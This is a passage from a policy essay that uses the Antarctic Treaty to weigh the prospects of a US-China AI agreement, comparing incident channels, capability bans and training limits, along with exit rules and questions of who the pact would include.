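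*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. But the trust dilemma depends on AI producing a sudden and overwhelming advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI spreads gradually through armies and economies, other states could probably keep up. Governments would then have less to fear from a race and would still benefit from a modest lead. Treasury Secretary Bessent seems to have this gradual kind of competition in mind. He told an interviewer in November that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported. The high stakes are therefore a much better argument for a pact on superintelligence than for one on the models companies sell today.

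### Before the weapons or after them

In Antarctica, at least, governments have found it much easier to give up something they were not yet doing. There were no nuclear weapons there when the twelve governments banned them, and nobody was mining there when the parties banned mining in 1991. But fleets were already fishing for krill off the Peninsula when Argentina and Chile proposed a marine reserve there, and China and Russia have blocked it. The overall limit on the krill catch has held, but for years it was far above what ships were catching.

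By this standard, AI is closer to krill than to missiles, because companies sell it to the public and armed forces are adopting it. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Like Trump and Xi, he thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Any limit the US and China write would therefore apply to systems and habits that already exist.

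But governments could still rule out capabilities that nobody has yet. Finke suggests restricting systems that can copy themselves without human help, do a large fraction of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyberattacks on their own at a certain level of skill. It may be too late to ban the last of these outright, given the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but a ban could still cover more serious attacks. A ban on systems that replace most intellectual work would be hard to define, and governments and companies would have to give up the most to accept it. Self-replication is the best candidate for a ban, because few businesses need a model that spreads by itself.

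In 1959, the treaty's drafters could write "nuclear explosion" with little risk of confusion. Nobody has an equally firm definition of a dangerous AI capability, and Finke warns that developers would look for ways around whatever wording the parties chose.

Starting early also does not guarantee success. Hatz describes research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951. In that period, governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, such as giving an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work, but none succeeded.

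A similar opening seemed to appear in November 2026. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. But in Shenzhen that month, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

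### Governments sign, companies build

The governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty also ran the stations, so they knew what they had built and could order their own staff to comply. An AI pact would bind governments to promises that companies would have to keep. The agents that entered Hugging Face and the Australian health portal ran on a company's models, and no government is known to have ordered either intrusion.

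Finke expects companies to work hard at meeting whatever condition would lift a limit, whether or not the danger had passed. A company that benefited from the limit might work just as hard to keep it. If the parties agreed to relax the rules after a period without accidents, someone who wanted to keep the rules could cause an accident.

Governments can control companies when they want to. The American chip restrictions of November 2026 cover foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A government that can regulate those rentals can probably make its own companies report a break-in. Some companies might welcome limits. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they favoured slower development, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

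The Antarctic parties have had less success with rules meant to bind private operators. According to an essay in IPS Journal, a political magazine, they adopted an annex to the environmental protocol in 2005 that would make operators carry insurance and pay for the damage they cause. More than twenty years later it is still not in force, because every government that had a vote in 2005 must approve it. The protocol's other five annexes, none of which makes operators pay for environmental damage, are all in force. An AI pact that waited for every party to pass laws on its companies could be delayed in the same way.

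### Who gains by waiting

A freeze suits parties that expect to lose little by waiting. Argentina's historic case for its sector will be as good in 2060 as it was in 1961, because Article IV stops rivals from improving theirs in the meantime. But a leading AI company that stopped work while its rivals continued would lose its advantage within a year, given Finke's estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

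Both governments also seem to expect their positions to improve. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making advanced chips. But Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. If each side expects to gain ground, neither wants an agreement that locks in its current position.

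Suppose that, in the trust dilemma, a state expects to win a race against its rival and so values the outcome in which both race at 1 instead of −3. Racing is then worth *r* + 1, and the state should hold back only if *r* is above 0.75. The same inspections might therefore satisfy a state that expects to lose a race but not one that expects to win.

Who objects to a freeze also depends on what it covers. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Hatz cites a finding by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The R Street Institute has the opposite worry about AI, that other countries would use any limit on American companies to catch up.

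Each objection applies to a different kind of limit. A cap on the size of training runs, set at a level both countries can reach, would let Chinese developers close much of the gap. If the cap stopped American progress, they might catch up in about seven months, long before the five-year agreement Finke recommends would end. But Finke expects better data and methods to keep improving models under a cap, so the Americans might keep part of their lead. A freeze on the number of chips each country owns would preserve the American advantage, and Beijing would probably see it as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

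The claimants in Antarctica did not have to decide whether to freeze a position they knew was weak, partly because nobody could say who was ahead. Britain, Argentina and Chile could each believe that a fair court would have ruled in its favour, and Article IV let all three keep believing it. AI developers publish test scores, which makes it harder for the trailing side to believe that it is freezing a strong position.

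Beliefs about winning can change, however. According to Boudreaux, the superpowers could agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. Boudreaux thinks a broad AI agreement is similarly unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. Until then, a country's expectation that it will lead may help some talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American position gives him more room to approve discussions. But a leader who thinks he is winning has little reason to accept limits, even if he is willing to set up a hotline.

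In Shenzhen, Xi said disagreements which "cannot be resolved immediately should be managed constructively". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* took this as a veiled reference to American chip restrictions. If so, the dispute Beijing most wants to set aside is about power, and the draft clause on values would not help with it.

### Apartheid and the Antarctic meetings

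Antarctica had no permanent population, so the treaty's negotiators did not have to consider how any government treated people living there. An AI agreement that sets values aside may leave a government's treatment of its own citizens unquestioned.

The Antarctic parties did face one dispute of this kind. South Africa was one of the twelve original parties, and its white minority government denied the vote to the Black majority. On 4 December 1986 the UN General Assembly called on the Consultative Parties to exclude South Africa from their meetings, according to *Question of Antarctica reviewed for fourth time; Assembly adopts three texts* (1987), but the parties did not do so.

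That decision had two good defences. Governments could still oppose apartheid elsewhere, and many did, through sanctions and at the UN. Antarctic cooperation also produced things like weather records, which gave the South African government almost nothing it could use against its citizens. The first defence would also work for an AI pact, provided the parties remained free to criticize one another.

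The second is less secure because some safety methods could help a censor. Developers want models that refuse to help make weapons even when a determined user tries to trick them. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases, though several members of the public did so within five days in a later open challenge. A method that stopped the remaining attacks would work equally well for refusing questions about pathogens and questions about a banned political movement. The exchange on testing that Bessent expects could include such methods.

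Chinese companies already have strong reasons to develop such methods, and much of the research is public, so a pact might add little. But the parties could reduce the risk further by sharing test questions and results without sharing the training methods that enforce refusals. Withholding those methods would sacrifice some safety, since a weakly protected model in either country is a danger to both.

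A pact might also protect citizens without mentioning their rights. Katzke and Futerman argue that a secret race to superintelligence would concentrate power in the hands of whoever controlled the system, even in a democracy. An agreement not to build it would spare people in both countries that danger without requiring either government to accept the other's idea of liberty. A pact that only arranged talks would not have this benefit.

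### The twelve and the United Nations

Some people affected by Antarctica live far from it and have no say in how governments manage it. Sadik writes that rising seas, fed partly by melting Antarctic ice, could cover up to 17 per cent of Bangladesh's coastal land by 2050. He wants Bangladesh, Tuvalu and other threatened countries to join the core group of decision makers. The treaty parties could not stop the melting by changing Antarctic rules, because its main cause is emissions elsewhere. But critics have long complained, as he does, that a small group of states decides for everyone.

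India's requests for a UN debate on Antarctica failed in 1956 and 1958, and others also sought a wider arrangement. According to a United Nations record, a British scheme of 1957 would have included the Soviet Union, and Walter Nash of New Zealand suggested UN trusteeship. The treaty ended these proposals for two decades. In September 1982, the Malaysian prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, called for a "new international agreement" on Antarctica.

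Malaysia put Antarctica on the General Assembly's agenda in 1983. The Christian Science Monitor's *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'* described this as a cautious first step, and noted that Malaysia and most other developing countries were not claiming the continent as the common heritage of mankind. That November, Antigua and Barbuda, Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka and Thailand sponsored a draft resolution, the United Nations' *Question of Antarctica* (1983).

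The demands grew. In 1984 the delegate of Antigua and Barbuda asked for changes that would make access to the treaty universal, according to United Nations records. In 1986, besides calling for South Africa's exclusion, the Assembly asked the treaty parties to send the secretary-general full information and to stop their negotiations on mining. Most of the parties refused to take part in the votes. In 1989 a speaker was still arguing that protecting Antarctica's environment should be a global responsibility and not the exclusive business of the signatories, according to another United Nations record.

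Any UN member could already join the treaty, so the main barrier was the research required for a vote. As IPS Journal notes, some of the excluded countries were not independent in 1959. Defenders of the treaty thought a UN regime would be worse. In *Antarctica Should Remain Off Limits to United Nations Meddling*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, warned that such a regime would damage both the environment and the prospects for using the continent's minerals.

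The treaty's voting rules have not changed, but more countries now meet them, and the number of Consultative Parties has risen from 16 in 1983 to 29. Malaysia and Pakistan joined the treaty in 2011 and 2012, without voting rights. The parties ignored the request to halt their mining talks, but banned mining within five years. The critics got part of what they wanted, though mainly for reasons other than their criticism.

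The US–China dialogue on AI includes fewer countries than the group that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Australia is not part of it, even though an OpenAI agent breached its health portal. Hatz reports a warning that schemes run by an exclusive group of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality. People make the same criticism of the nuclear regime.

Excluding other countries from the Antarctic Treaty was unfair to them but did little to endanger the freeze, because the twelve signatories included every government with a station on the continent. Countries outside an AI pact could undermine it. Finke assumes that some other state might still be able to build advanced systems even if China and all the NATO countries signed. Two parties could start an incident channel and let any country send and receive notices without giving it a vote on anything else. But a limit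 on training would need to include every government whose companies could exceed it.

### How to leave

Finke compares the exit rules of eight sets of international agreements and finds that none defines when its purpose has been achieved. The rules mainly cover states that want to leave early. The table compares some of these rules with the Antarctic rules and Finke's own proposal.

| Agreement | How long it lasts | Notice before leaving | What happened |
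|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No end date | Two years, after an amendment fails | Nobody has left |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | Two years | Japan gave notice, which ended it for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | First 25 years, now no end date | Three months | North Korea announced that it was leaving |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | No end date | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
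| New START, 2010 | Ten years, extended by five | Three months | Russia suspended its part, and the treaty expired |
| Finke's AI proposal | Five years, with a possible two more | Four months | |

Finke says that withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty takes six months' notice, but the treaty requires three. Under Finke's AI agreement, the agreement's own organization would draw up conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties rejected those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

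The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to match the leading parties and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so the parties would have time to respond. Nearly three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study by Koremenos and Nau required longer notice. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could develop advanced AI.

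Leaving the Antarctic Treaty takes at least four years, and governments can accept this because they lose little by waiting. An AI pact probably needs a faster exit, which would protect the remaining parties less. A government that already had the chips could start a forbidden training run on the day its notice expired and finish within weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to stay in its data centres until that day, and the other parties would need to know how many chips it had.

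Finke thinks a ban on a well-defined dangerous capability might not need an end date, because it would target the danger itself, whereas a cap on computation is only a rough substitute for doing that.

A promise not to use the pact against another party's values should outlast the pact. Otherwise a government could leave and then publish what its testers had learned about a rival's models. The draft clause therefore needs one more paragraph:

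> 5. A Party that leaves this Pact remains bound by paragraphs 1 to 3.

Article IV has no such provision, and experts disagree about what claimants would do if the treaty ended.

The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen has no exit rule. According to VOA, the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. Trump has two years left in office, and his successor could drop the understanding without telling anyone.

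### Three kinds of pact

An incident channel needs few of the conditions that helped in 1959, since it requires governments to give up little and leaves both free to pursue a lead. A ban on one capability depends mostly on timing and on a definition that developers cannot evade. A limit on training lacks most of the conditions, although it is easier to enforce than a limit on research because few companies have enough chips. The entries in the table below are judgements. Someone who accepts Katzke and Futerman's account of superintelligence would be more hopeful about the last column, because on that account a state has less to gain from racing.

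| Condition in Antarctica | Notice of incidents | Ban on one capability | Limits on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties gave up little | Yes, mainly some secrecy | Yes, if the capability has few legitimate uses | No |
| The rule came before the activity | No, but notice doesn't require it | Yes, if governments act in time | No, though it could come before larger runs |
| Governments controlled the activity | Only if companies must report to them | Partly, through tests of new models | Partly, through control of chips |
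| Nobody expected a lasting lead | No, but a lead does little harm here | Partly | No |
| No population was affected | Mostly, if notices omit political content | Yes for most dangers, less so if parties share methods of refusal | Mostly, apart from the monitoring of researchers |
| Every state able to break the rule took part | Two states can start | No, others may develop it later | No |
| Slow exit was tolerable | Yes | Yes, if the definition lasts | No |
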